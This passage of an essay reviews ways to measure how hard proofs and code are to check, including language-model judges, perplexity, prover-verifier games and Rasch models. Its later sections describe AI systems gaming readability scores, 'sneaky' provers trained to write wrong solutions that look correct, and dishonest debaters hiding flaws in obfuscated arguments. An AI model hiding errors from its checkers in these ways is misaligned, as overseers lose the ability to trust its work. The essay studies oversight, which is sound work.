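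How people read also affects what they find. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies in which programmers who first spent longer scanning the whole code found errors faster. The mathematicians at Loughborough didn't scan in this way, so proofs and programs may call for different reading habits, or mathematicians may benefit from scanning first. Checklists also make code review more efficient, according to a University of Zurich study by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves reported in the magazine Horizons. A checklist doesn't change the code, so no measure of the text could have predicted the improvement.

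### Carrying the measures over to proofs

The metrics may be less useful for proofs than for programs. Someone unsure what a loop does can run it on an input, and most of the experiments above asked only for the result on one input. Checking a proof is harder because the proof has to hold in every case, and an example can refute it but not establish it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study in which Nadia Kasto and Jacqueline Whalley compared several metrics with students' answers in a programming exam. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with performance on questions about what code would output, but no metric correlated with performance on questions asking students to explain in plain English what the code was for.

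Programs also leave a record of what reviewers missed, because users run into the bugs. This record let Rahman and colleagues study hundreds of thousands of changes without recruiting anyone. There is much less of a record for published proofs, since few people use a lemma in a way that would expose a mistake, and the kernel prevents most mistakes in the steps of formal proofs. Mistaken definitions in formal libraries are an exception, because corrections to them stay in the library's history. Researchers could use that history to check who reviewed the original definition and how long it was.

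Control-flow metrics have only a rough counterpart in proofs, which branch into cases but don't loop. Data-flow metrics carry over more directly, because the arrows in a proof graph also show dependencies. Given the results for DepDegree, these dependencies seem a better starting point than a version of McCabe's count adapted to proofs, although 16 programs are weak evidence for that.

In *Towards Formal Proof Metrics* (2016), David Aspinall and Cezary Kaliszyk adapted software metrics to formal proofs. They started with metrics for object-oriented programs, in which programmers group related functions into classes. In a proof library, a file of related results is roughly like a class, and its lemmas are like the functions. This comparison let them define counterparts of coupling, which measures how much a class relies on others, and cohesion, which measures how far its contents belong together.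 If a file uses lemmas from 25 other files, for example, a change in any of them may break it, and a reader may have to consult all 25. Aspinall and Kaliszyk checked that the metrics had sensible mathematical properties and applied them to libraries from different proof assistants, including successive versions of the same library.

They wanted to help people maintain large proof libraries and find files that need reorganising, and the metrics may work well for that. They did not test whether the metrics predict how long readers take or what readers miss. One such test might not settle the question. Bill Curtis and colleagues found in 1979 that cyclomatic complexity was related to how well programmers understood code, but Peitek and colleagues found no such link.

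Another reason for caution is that most participants were students reading a screenful of code. Peitek and colleagues also deliberately removed the context that would have let them recognise what a program was for, and experts checking a long proof rely heavily on such recognition. The code-review experiment used professionals and longer texts, but many participants dropped out. Ninety-two people submitted the small review and only 50 finished all three, with 37 giving up during one of the large ones. Those who stayed spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second. Researchers who ask people to check long proofs should expect many dropouts too, and should include them in the results.

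## Using language models as substitute readers

Experiments with readers are slow, and experts are the hardest readers to recruit. A language model, a program that predicts text one token at a time, can process hundreds of proofs overnight. Researchers have used models in place of readers in three ways: asking a model which of two texts is harder, measuring the probability a model assigns to each part of a text, and testing whether a weak model can tell sound solutions from flawed ones. All three methods depend on models having trouble in roughly the same places as people.

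### Asking a model to compare proofs

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used a model as a judge to compare proofs by 13 AI models. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 problems at the level of high-school competitions. Each problem has a definite answer, which makes wrong solutions easier to catch, but the models also had to write a complete proof.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, compares two correct proofs of the same problem and chooses between them separately on computational ease and cognitive simplicity. Computational ease means avoiding long algebra, enumeration and case checking. Cognitive simplicity means using accessible techniques and few hard-to-see connections. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time is cognitively simple but computationally heavy. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on leaves a single multiplication,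 but the reader has to see why the pairs help.

A Bradley-Terry model, the same kind that researchers use for comparisons by people, turns the choices into ratings. Petrov and colleagues added a term, γ, because model judges tend to favour a proof for its position, whatever its content:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_A − b_B + γ)).

Here b is higher for models whose proofs the judge prefers, and the published rating is 400b + 1200. Ignoring position, a model rated 400 points above another wins about 73 per cent of their comparisons, or odds of about 2.7 to 1.

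The comparisons include only proofs that pass a correctness check by GPT-OSS-120B. The model first checks the final answer and then whether every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The team compared the model's verdicts on a sample of 200 solutions with those of a stronger model and resolved the disagreements by hand. The check was right 93.5 per cent of the time, and ten of its 13 mistakes were accepting proofs that left out an important step.

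When Petrov and colleagues removed the filter, ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight. A wrong proof can look simple because the hard part is missing. Anyone using a model to rank informal proofs by difficulty therefore has to check first that they are correct. For formal proofs, the proof assistant's kernel does this check.

ProofRank measures conciseness differently. A model shortens the proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and then

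conciseness ratio = words in the original / words in the shortened version.

A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5. Values near 1 mean there was little to remove. The shortened version may not be the shortest possible. When the team used a different model, it cut more from every proof, but the ranking barely changed. A more serious problem is that a sentence explaining why the author tries something can count as padding, because it isn't part of the logical argument. Petrov and colleagues accept that beginners may need detail that experts would rather skip.

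### Does the judge agree with people?

Three members of the team and one outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of proofs. They gave 112 verdicts on each quality, 90 of them from the team. Two verdicts score 100 per cent if they match, 50 if only one is a preference, and 0 if they conflict, so tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent.

| Quality | Agreement within the team | Outsider and team | Automatic measure and people |
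|---|---|---|---|
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 59.9% |

When asked to compare proofs, the judge agreed with people on the two kinds of difficulty about as well as people agreed with one another. It matched people's preferences only about two-thirds of the time when it instead scored each proof from 0 to 10, which takes less compute.

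The samples are small, however. The 85.3 per cent figure is based on 90 verdicts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 93 per cent, and the outsider judged only 22 pairs. The team also used validation experiments to refine its prompts, so agreement may be somewhat lower on new proofs.

People barely agreed about conciseness, so the ratio had no settled human opinion to match. The annotators explained that proofs were wordy in different ways, and that their verdicts depended on which redundant parts they noticed. Plain word count did even worse, matching their judgements 42.3 per cent of the time.

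All these figures measure how well the judge agrees with people's opinions. Nobody timed the annotators or planted errors for them to find. A model could match mathematicians' opinions of which proof is harder without predicting which errors they would miss. Similarly, the judges of student summaries agreed with one another but not with the comprehension test.

### Ratings, accuracy and style

| Model | Conciseness ratio | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Problems solved |
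|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.46 | 1609 | 1256 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.93 | 1566 | 1338 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.43 | 1636 | 1306 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.51 | 1027 | 1169 | 60.7% |
| GLM-5 | 2.78 | 829 | 1182 | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.64 | 1414 | 1215 | 29.3% |

The models differ far more in how much calculation their proofs involve than in cognitive simplicity. DeepSeek V4 Pro would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro about 82 per cent of the time on computational ease but only 58 per cent of the time on cognitive simplicity. The best and worst of the 13 models on cognitive simplicity are only 242 points apart, which means the best would be preferred 65 per cent of the time. Switching models is therefore not a very effective way to get proofs that are easier to follow.

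Petrov and colleagues report correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between accuracy and the ratings for conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, and conclude that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of these qualities. With only 13 models, though, a correlation of 0.3 has a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. Qwen3.5-397B is a clearer case. It solved the fewest problems, but its correct proofs relied less on calculation than most models' did, apparently because it looked for neater ideas in geometry where other models worked everything out in coordinates.

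The team also asked 11 of the models to change their style. The third column below shows how often the new style would beat the old one, based on the median rating change.

| Instruction | Median rating change | Wins for the new style | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest fall for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to follow | +66 | 54% | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| Harder to follow | −262 | 34% | −1.1 | 11.8 |
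| Less calculation | +250 | 65% | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | 39% | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Shorter, mild prompt | +634 | 83% | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Shorter, strong prompt | +1,114 | 94% | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Asking a model for an easier proof hardly helps. Asking for a shorter one does help, but it also causes the largest drop in correct proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest, from solving 93 per cent of the problems to about 62 per cent. When asked to be brief, models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The reader then has less text to read but has to supply the missing reasons, which is much of the work of checking.

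### How predictable the text is

A language model also provides a measure without anyone asking it for an opinion. As it processes a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, its perplexity is 1/p. For a passage of n tokens, the usual average is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, their individual perplexities are 2, 2 and 100, and the passage has a perplexity of about 7.4. The one improbable token is hard to detect from this average, so the highest token perplexity can be more useful for finding a difficult spot. Bits per token, which Aryal used to compare Lean libraries, are the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Mathlib's 5.15 bits per token correspond to a perplexity of about 36, and the 7.00 bits for OpenAI's library correspond to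 128.

People read improbable words more slowly, and something similar seems to hold for code. In an experiment by Casey Casalnuovo and colleagues, programmers took longer and made more mistakes on versions of the same program with higher perplexity. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, by Youssef Abdelsalam and colleagues, compared perplexity with brain activity. It used earlier recordings of the eye movements and scalp electrical activity of 24 programmers as they each worked out the results of 72 short pieces of Java. Some pieces contained an atom of confusion, and others were equivalents without one.

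The recordings show a signal near the front of the head roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds after the eyes land on a confusing spot. In ordinary language, the same signal appears when a sentence ends with a plausible but unexpected word. For example, most people expect "he bought her a pearl necklace for her" to end with "collection", so ending it with "birthday" produces the signal.

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave the confusing versions higher perplexity, mostly in the few tokens that make up the atom. In one example, the maximum there rose from 1 to 555, while the average for the whole piece rose only from 20 to 26. Across the confusing pieces, maximum perplexity in the atom had a correlation of 0.47 with the strength of the brain signal. In the plain versions the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Perplexity therefore reflected differences between atoms already known to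 be confusing, but it did not indicate where readers had to work harder at the matching places in the plain versions.

Abdelsalam and colleagues then searched for peaks in perplexity without using the list of known atoms. They found 46 of the 72 atoms, but they also flagged 112 places in the plain versions, almost as many as the 115 in the confusing ones. Some of the flagged places in plain code may be difficult, because perplexity and the brain signal had a correlation of 0.31 across them. For those that didn't overlap with the rewritten atoms, the estimate was 0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero. A reviewer could use the peaks as a list of places to look at, but about half of them would be in code already written plainly.

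The search also had to ignore names and type declarations, because a model can't predict a new name from the little text before it. Most of the difference in predictability between Mathlib and OpenAI's library came from names too. Proofs introduce names constantly, so anyone using perplexity on them would need a similar filter. That filter might hide an unfamiliar concept that slows readers down.

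Some mistakes are dangerous because they are predictable. The Lean claim that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n fails at n = 0, but anyone who knows algebra would expect the last symbol to be n. A model would probably give that symbol low perplexity, and readers would pass over it for the same reason. A search for peaks in perplexity would therefore miss one of the places where a warning helps most.

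### Difficulty from a model's own attempts

Another way to estimate difficulty is to have models solve problems and measure how long their solutions are or how improbable their tokens are. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, tested this with six models on 1,000 problems sampled from each of two collections. Experts had graded each problem's difficulty, largely by the age and level of the students it was meant for. The better measures correlated with these grades at about 0.35 to 0.40.

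The relation almost disappeared on 360 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, where all the correlations were below 0.10. These problems cover only the top three grades in the set, and a narrow range usually weakens a correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of the students who took the competition still had a correlation of 0.80 with the same grades. Students did worse as the grade rose, while the models did about equally well at all three grades.

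Helzerman and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict the grade from the problem and a human solution. It predicted the exact grade 42 to 57 per cent of the time on problems from the collection it had trained on, but only 29 to 37 per cent of the time on the other collection. It had evidently learned something about the competitions as well as about difficulty. A text measure trained on Mathlib could fail in the same way on a library with different conventions.

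These results concern solving problems, and a proof that is hard to find can be easy to check. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Stronger models won't necessarily help, because a model that solves nearly every problem has little variation in accuracy to compare with human difficulty.

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, studied a task closer to checking. A reader has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, and the model has to identify whether the decision requires one sentence, requires several, or can't be made from the passage. The best of eight models scored 75.5 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for human experts. The larger models scored close to 90 at judging the statements themselves, so they mostly interpreted the passages correctly. But even when models judged a statement correctly, they sometimes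 misidentified the sentences they had relied on. A model could make the same mistake when asked which earlier lines a proof step depends on. For a formal proof, a model isn't needed because a program can read these dependencies from the proof graph.

### Letting a weaker model check

If even a weak model can reliably tell a sound proof from a flawed one, perhaps people can too. The idea comes from work on training AI systems to produce solutions that are easy to check.

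In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. They first rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

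The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, then practises writing solutions that the verifier scores highly. These must be correct when it plays a helpful role and incorrect when it plays a sneaky one. The next round's verifier also trains on the prover's solutions.

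The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for that problem and role. Suppose the average is 3, and one correct and one incorrect solution both score 5. In the helpful role, the correct solution gets +2 and the incorrect one gets −2. The sneaky role reverses these signs. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, so the prover is penalized even for a correct solution if the verifier can't follow it and scores it low.

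After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged solutions from before the training, and the prover solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Training worked when the verifier used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the solutions were again hard for people to check. The team suspects that a prover can predict the mistakes of a model much like itself, though they couldn't rule out poor training settings. When the prover had no separate roles and just tried to get high scores, people's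 accuracy didn't change significantly.

Unlike the ProofRank annotators, these people checked solutions against known answers while being timed, so the study is more direct evidence about checking. But the problems were for schoolchildren, and people may not have become better at checking. Over the rounds, they became more accurate on helpful solutions and less accurate on sneaky ones. If most of the helpful solutions they saw were correct, accepting more solutions of both kinds could explain both changes. The data on sneaky solutions also came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. Comparing how often people accepted sound and flawed solutions in the same style would show whether they had become better at telling them apart.

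The same caution applies to a model's verdicts. *Beyond Clause Count* reports that when language models decide whether logical formulas can be made true, their overall accuracy often hides a strong bias towards one answer. An experimenter using a weak model as a measure should therefore give it sound and flawed versions of each proof and compute d′, as with people. The size of the smallest model that reaches, say, a d′ of 2 could then serve as the measure of the proof's difficulty. Running one model a hundred times doesn't replace a hundred readers, though, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every run.

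Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model find the solution and another explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it and train a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Their stated aim is to let less capable AI systems check the output. A separate test is needed to show whether people also find it easier to check.

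Formal proofs suit this division of work particularly well. If the translator outputs another Lean proof, such as Sernau and colleagues' readable version of the Riemann proof, the kernel can confirm that it still proves the same theorem. The kernel can't check an informal translation, which could leave out a condition or gloss over a difficult step.

### Where models and people read differently

When a language model reaches step 48 of a short proof, it can usually still access step 1 exactly as written, while a person has to remember it or look back. Moving a fact closer to its use lowers the pebble count but might make no difference to a model, in which case a model judge would miss the kind of difficulty that pebble counts are supposed to measure. An experimenter could easily test this by giving a judge both orders of a few hundred Metamath proofs. If people preferred one order but the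 model's choices were no better than chance, that would suggest the model doesn't detect this difficulty.

Models can still be less consistent on long texts. When Petrov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to group proofs by method, they repeated the grouping on smaller selections to see whether the same proofs stayed together. The groupings agreed 88.6 per cent of the time when the model was given short summaries, and 79.4 per cent when it was given the full proofs. They attribute the difference to irrelevant detail in the full proofs. Too much detail also makes it hard for people to follow an argument, so a model may be a better substitute for human readers when measuring this kind of difficulty than when measuring the effort of remembering a distant premise.

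Models also draw on far more background than any one reader has. In number theory, the models in ProofRank often used obscure techniques that didn't appear in the human solutions the team had collected. On average, 24 per cent of their correct solutions used a method outside that collection. The collection was incomplete, so these methods may not be new, but many readers won't know them. A model judge trained on many uses of a technique may rate a proof as simple when a competent mathematician would have to look the technique up.

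Telling the judge to imagine a less knowledgeable reader may not be enough. Under the abandoned 0-to-10 scale for cognitive simplicity, the judge had to classify the hardest concept in a proof as middle-school, olympiad or research level, and it did so inconsistently. It would be safer to give the judge an explicit list of what the reader knows, as in the reading-load count, and ask it only about the proof's other demands.

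Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Suppose that two models each miss 20 out of 100 flawed proofs. If their failures are unrelated, about four get past both. If they miss the same proofs, all 20 get past both, and the second model adds nothing. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between. Petrov and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models are worse at judging their own solutions than those of people or other models. A flaw that one model wrote and another accepted may therefore be the kind that needs a human reader.

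Perplexity can also make model-written text look easier than it is. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite a study that found perplexity to be more even in code written by language models than in code written by people. If proofs are similar, machine-generated proofs will have fewer perplexity peaks to guide a reader, even if they are just as hard to check. ProofRank provides some contrary evidence for models used as judges. GPT-OSS-120B was both the judge and one of the 13 provers, and it gave its own proofs one of the lowest ratings for cognitive simplicity, so its ratings weren't obviously biased towards its own style.

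Newer models may not make better substitutes. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite studies of ordinary language in which models beyond a certain size matched human reading less closely as they grew. Their own experiment, on code, found no such turning point, as models with between 1.3 and 32 billion parameters gave very similar results. Experimenters should therefore try several sizes and keep the model whose results best match people's, even if a larger one is better at mathematics.

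## Testing a measure before relying on it

Dozens of numbers can be computed from a proof, and some will match the results of a small experiment by luck. To be worth using, a measure has to predict how well new readers will check new proofs, and predict it better than the proof's length does. It also has to keep working once authors know it is in use.

### Separating the reader from the proof

An experimenter first needs an estimate of each proof's difficulty that doesn't depend on who read it. If undergraduates judge proof A correctly 50 per cent of the time and specialists judge proof B correctly 73 per cent of the time, B could still be the harder proof, because the specialists might have scored above 73 per cent on A.

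The Rasch model, which test designers use for school examinations, gives every reader an ability and every proof a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct verdict is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A reader of ability 1 succeeds 73 per cent of the time at difficulty 0, half the time at difficulty 1 and 27 per cent of the time at difficulty 2. If the undergraduates above have ability 0 and the specialists have ability 2, then A has difficulty 0 and B has difficulty 1. The specialists would then have judged A correctly 88 per cent of the time.

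To learn that the specialists are stronger, the experimenter needs some people to read both proofs. The readers who judge exactly one of the two correctly show which proof is harder. In the model, the odds that such a reader got A right rather than B are e^(difficulty of B − difficulty of A), whatever the reader's ability. If 30 readers got only A right and 11 got only B right, B is harder by ln(30/11), or about 1.0. When about half the readers judge a proof correctly, 100 readers are enough to estimate its difficulty to within about 0.4 either way, and 25 readers to within about 0.8.

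Proof checking doesn't fit the model perfectly. A reader who guesses will be right half the time, but the model lets the chance of success fall to zero on a very hard proof. Asking readers to point to the flaw mostly removes this problem. A reader who accepts everything gets every sound proof right and every flawed one wrong. To account for this, the experimenter needs to either give the sound and flawed versions separate difficulties or estimate each reader's threshold as part of d′.

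The model also assumes that the proofs have the same order of difficulty for everyone. That is false for a number theorist and an analyst who each know only their own field. To test this assumption, the experimenter can compare number theorists and analysts who have the same overall score. If one group does much better on a proof, that proof has no single difficulty, and its difficulty should be estimated separately for each group.

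### What a measure adds to length

Long texts take more time and contain more places to go wrong, so almost anything that grows with length will seem to predict difficulty. Software researchers were slow to account for this. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) examined a large telecommunications system written in C++. Like earlier studies, it found that several metrics were associated with faults that had caused failures in use. After controlling for the size of each class, it found that none of the metrics was associated with faults.

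One way to allow for size is partial correlation, which *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) defines as the relationship between two variables when a third stays constant. If r(m,o) is the correlation between metric and outcome, and s stands for size, then

partial correlation = (r(m,o) − r(m,s) × r(o,s)) / √((1 − r(m,s)²) × (1 − r(o,s)²)).

For example, a metric might have a correlation of 0.5 with reading time. But if proof size has a correlation of 0.6 with reading time and 0.8 with the metric, the partial correlation between the metric and reading time, controlling for size, is (0.5 − 0.48) / (0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.04.

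Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, applied this test to 52 metrics for software built around language models, using the maintenance history of 118 components. Only ten metrics kept a significant association after controlling for size, and the association for cyclomatic complexity fell to 0.06. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three of 52 useless metrics would pass by chance. The metrics with the strongest remaining associations, around 0.4, count how many different things a component has to manage, such as separate stores of memory. For a proof, the equivalent would be the number of different definitions and lemmas it uses.

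*An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) summarizes some critics' view that code metrics other than size are only as good as their correlation with it. Using language models in place of human readers doesn't avoid this problem. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), classical code metrics only weakly predict whether a language model understands a program, and mostly because longer programs are harder for it.

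In *Revisiting the Debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) studied 733,577 Java methods from 47 projects and disagree with the critics. They attribute part of the dispute to the common practice of dividing the metric by the number of lines, which doesn't remove the effect of size. Cyclomatic complexity starts at 1, so a trivial three-line method scores a third of a point per line, more than many long, complicated methods. Pebbles per step would mislead in the same way. A three-step use of modus ponens has a peak of 2 pebbles, or 0.67 per step, while a 15-step proof with a peak of 5 has 0.33 per step.

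Chowdhury and colleagues predicted how often programmers changed each method, first from its size alone and then from its size and one other metric. Every metric improved the fit, and a readability score improved it by at least 10 per cent in more than four-fifths of the projects. However, a method can also change often because users want new features.

Controlling for size at all is also disputed. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics"*, argued that size shouldn't count as a confounder because it doesn't come causally before the other metrics. A proof may well be long because its argument is intricate, and then holding length constant removes some of the difficulty that a measure ought to detect. Controlling for length can still show whether the measure is worth computing when anyone can count lines, but it can't show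 whether changing the structure of a proof would make it easier to check.

Researchers can do some of this testing before recruiting any readers. Lavazza (2021), in *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures*, found that a few traditional measures predict cognitive complexity fairly accurately, so cognitive complexity seems to provide little new information. Agreement between similar measures also proves little about whether they are valid. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) warns that three metrics that count nearly the same thing can give an illusion of independent support. For example, cumulative pebble cost and total distance would agree perfectly on proofs that use each result once, even if neither was related to how hard readers find those proofs to check.

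### Predicting new proofs and new readers

A measure with enough adjustable parts can fit any experiment after the fact. The experimenter should therefore set aside some proofs and some readers, fit two formulas to the rest, and use both to predict the difficulties of the proofs left out:

length alone: difficulty = a + b × log(length)

length and measure: difficulty = a + b × log(length) + c × measure

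If the average squared error is 0.50 with length alone and 0.40 with the measure added, the measure has removed a fifth of the error. If the error stays at 0.50 or rises, the measure has not improved the predictions, even if it fitted the first set well.

All versions of one proof have to go in the same group. Otherwise the formula can do well on the second version just because it was fitted to the difficulty of the first. Some of the proofs set aside for testing should also come from a different library, since the model trained to grade competition problems did much worse on a collection it hadn't been trained on.

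Xu and colleagues tested their metrics on 20 components from six new projects, and the two strongest did about as well as before. This is encouraging, but with 20 components a correlation of 0.4 has a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.7.

A measure that predicts difficulty better than length does may still not be accurate enough to rely on. Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023), in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, measured how long programmers took to complete maintenance tasks correctly, and concluded that acceptable predictions seem to require information about the development process as well as the code. Someone deciding which lemmas an expert should read will want to know how large the measure's remaining errors are, as well as how much it improves on length.

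### Checking the range

A measure can work on one kind of text and fail on another. Chowdhury and colleagues found that nesting depth predicts changes to small methods better than changes to large ones, because its values stop varying much once a method is large. A measure based on peak pebbles might have the same problem with research proofs if nearly all of them go well beyond what people can remember.

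Correlations also depend on the spread of the material. If a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty across a wide range of proofs, and the relation is equally strong throughout, the correlation drops to about 0.35 among proofs with half the spread. Conversely, adding a few one-line exercises and a few very hard proofs to an experiment can make a mediocre measure look good.

Short proofs may also lack the kind of difficulty that matters most. Textbook authors choose proofs whose definitions the students already know, so a count of unfamiliar definitions would be close to zero for every proof and would seem useless. Commelin and Topaz think prerequisites account for most of the unavoidable difficulty in research mathematics, so the same count might be the best predictor available there. Experiments on one-page proofs or 30-line programs can't show whether it is.

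### A study with length held fixed

To find out whether structure itself affects checking, an experimenter has to change the structure while keeping the argument and length the same. One feasible study would use eight theorems that doctoral students can follow, with proofs of about 25 steps. Each proof would have eight versions that combine the two settings of each feature below.

| Feature | Setting expected to help | Setting expected to hinder | Why length stays the same |
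|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Each result appears shortly before its use | Several results wait many steps for their use | Both contain the same steps |
| Step size | Small inferences spread evenly over the steps | Several packed into one step, with routine steps split elsewhere | Both have the same number of steps |
| Lemmas | Three lemmas that each make sense alone | Three lemmas cut at arbitrary points | Both have three lemmas of similar length |

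The experimenter would trim the wording until the versions' word counts match within a few per cent. Half the copies would contain a seeded error, the same false inference in every version of a given proof. The error should be in one of the inferences that the uneven version packs together, since an error elsewhere would hardly test step size. If the proofs were written in Lean first, the kernel could check that the sound versions are sound and that the flawed ones fail at the seeded error. Readers would see the proofs in ordinary notation.

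Each reader would check proofs of all eight theorems, each in a different version, and four of the proofs would contain an error. With 16 groups of readers, every version of every proof would be read equally often with and without an error. Ninety-six readers would provide 384 readings of flawed proofs, and each feature would divide these into two sets of 192. That would be enough to detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 60 to 45 per cent about four times out of five, if readings by the same person are roughly independent. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent would take about 190 readers.

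The experimenters would write down each measure's predictions in advance. Pebble counts, for instance, predict that readers miss more errors when the order of a proof leaves a longer wait between proving results and using them. If the doctoral students miss equally many errors in both orders, pebble counts shouldn't guide review of proofs like these. If they miss more in the order with the longer wait, a few specialists could then check lemmas from recent research papers, as a small test of whether the effect also appears there.

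### When authors write for the score

Everything so far assumes that authors aren't trying to get a low score. Once a low score brings a reward, they may find ways to lower it without helping readers. AI systems are likely to be especially good at this. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that if you give AI systems a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

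One trick is to hide a hard step in a smooth sentence, such as "by continuity, the bound extends to the endpoint". The sentence is short, uses familiar words and counts as one step, so most text measures would give it a low score. But the step is valid only if the function is continuous at the endpoint, and checking that may be the hardest part of the proof. For example, if a function is 0 for every x below 1 and 5 at x = 1, a bound of 2 holds below 1 but fails at 1.

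Another trick is to split one hard lemma into many that look easy. If an author divides a step that half of readers can follow into ten steps that 93 per cent can each follow, the highest step difficulty falls from 0.69 to 0.07. But if failures are independent from step to step, only half of readers will get through all ten. Adding up the difficulties avoids this problem, because the total stays at 0.69. However, an author of an informal proof can lower the total by leaving steps out.

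Before anyone relies on a measure, experimenters can test whether rewriting a proof can lower its score without making errors easier to find. They would take proofs that people have already checked, ask authors or a language model to rewrite them for the lowest possible score, and put the same errors back in. If the scores fall but new readers miss as many errors as before, the measure no longer tracks difficulty. Prover-verifier games include a similar test by rewarding a model for wrong solutions that look right. The test must be repeated whenever the proofs come from different authors or a different model, since a stronger model may find tricks that a weaker one missed.

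### Flaws that nobody can locate

Measures of this kind fail on some arguments even when every step is clear. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems. Two debaters defend opposite answers and narrow the discussion to smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can decide one. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

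A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that nobody has factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, by saying that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of the number into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, 999 of the claims are true. A judge who checked 30 ranges at random would find the false claim only 3 per cent of the time. A measure that scored each claim separately would be scoring a thousand short, clear statements, almost all of them correct.

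Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried by the physics arguments in their experiments, where they saw no reliable way to tell the dishonest ones from the honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of many places could undermine them. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so an unsound argument can look like a sound one.

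They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. If the conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the steps were wrong, 30 random checks would find a wrong step 96 per cent of the time in such a case. Most proofs lack this protection because a single false step can invalidate them.

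Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply with different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover divides the problem into subclaims, and an estimator only has to say how probable each is. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on smaller claims until a person judges the last one.

The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. If the prover claims that each of ten ranges contains no factor, and one claim is false but neither side knows which, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.9. A prover who always answers "too low" then gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain over many questions close to zero without using vastly more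 computation than the prover.

An honest prover is sure of winning only under two further assumptions: that she can answer every subclaim correctly, and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

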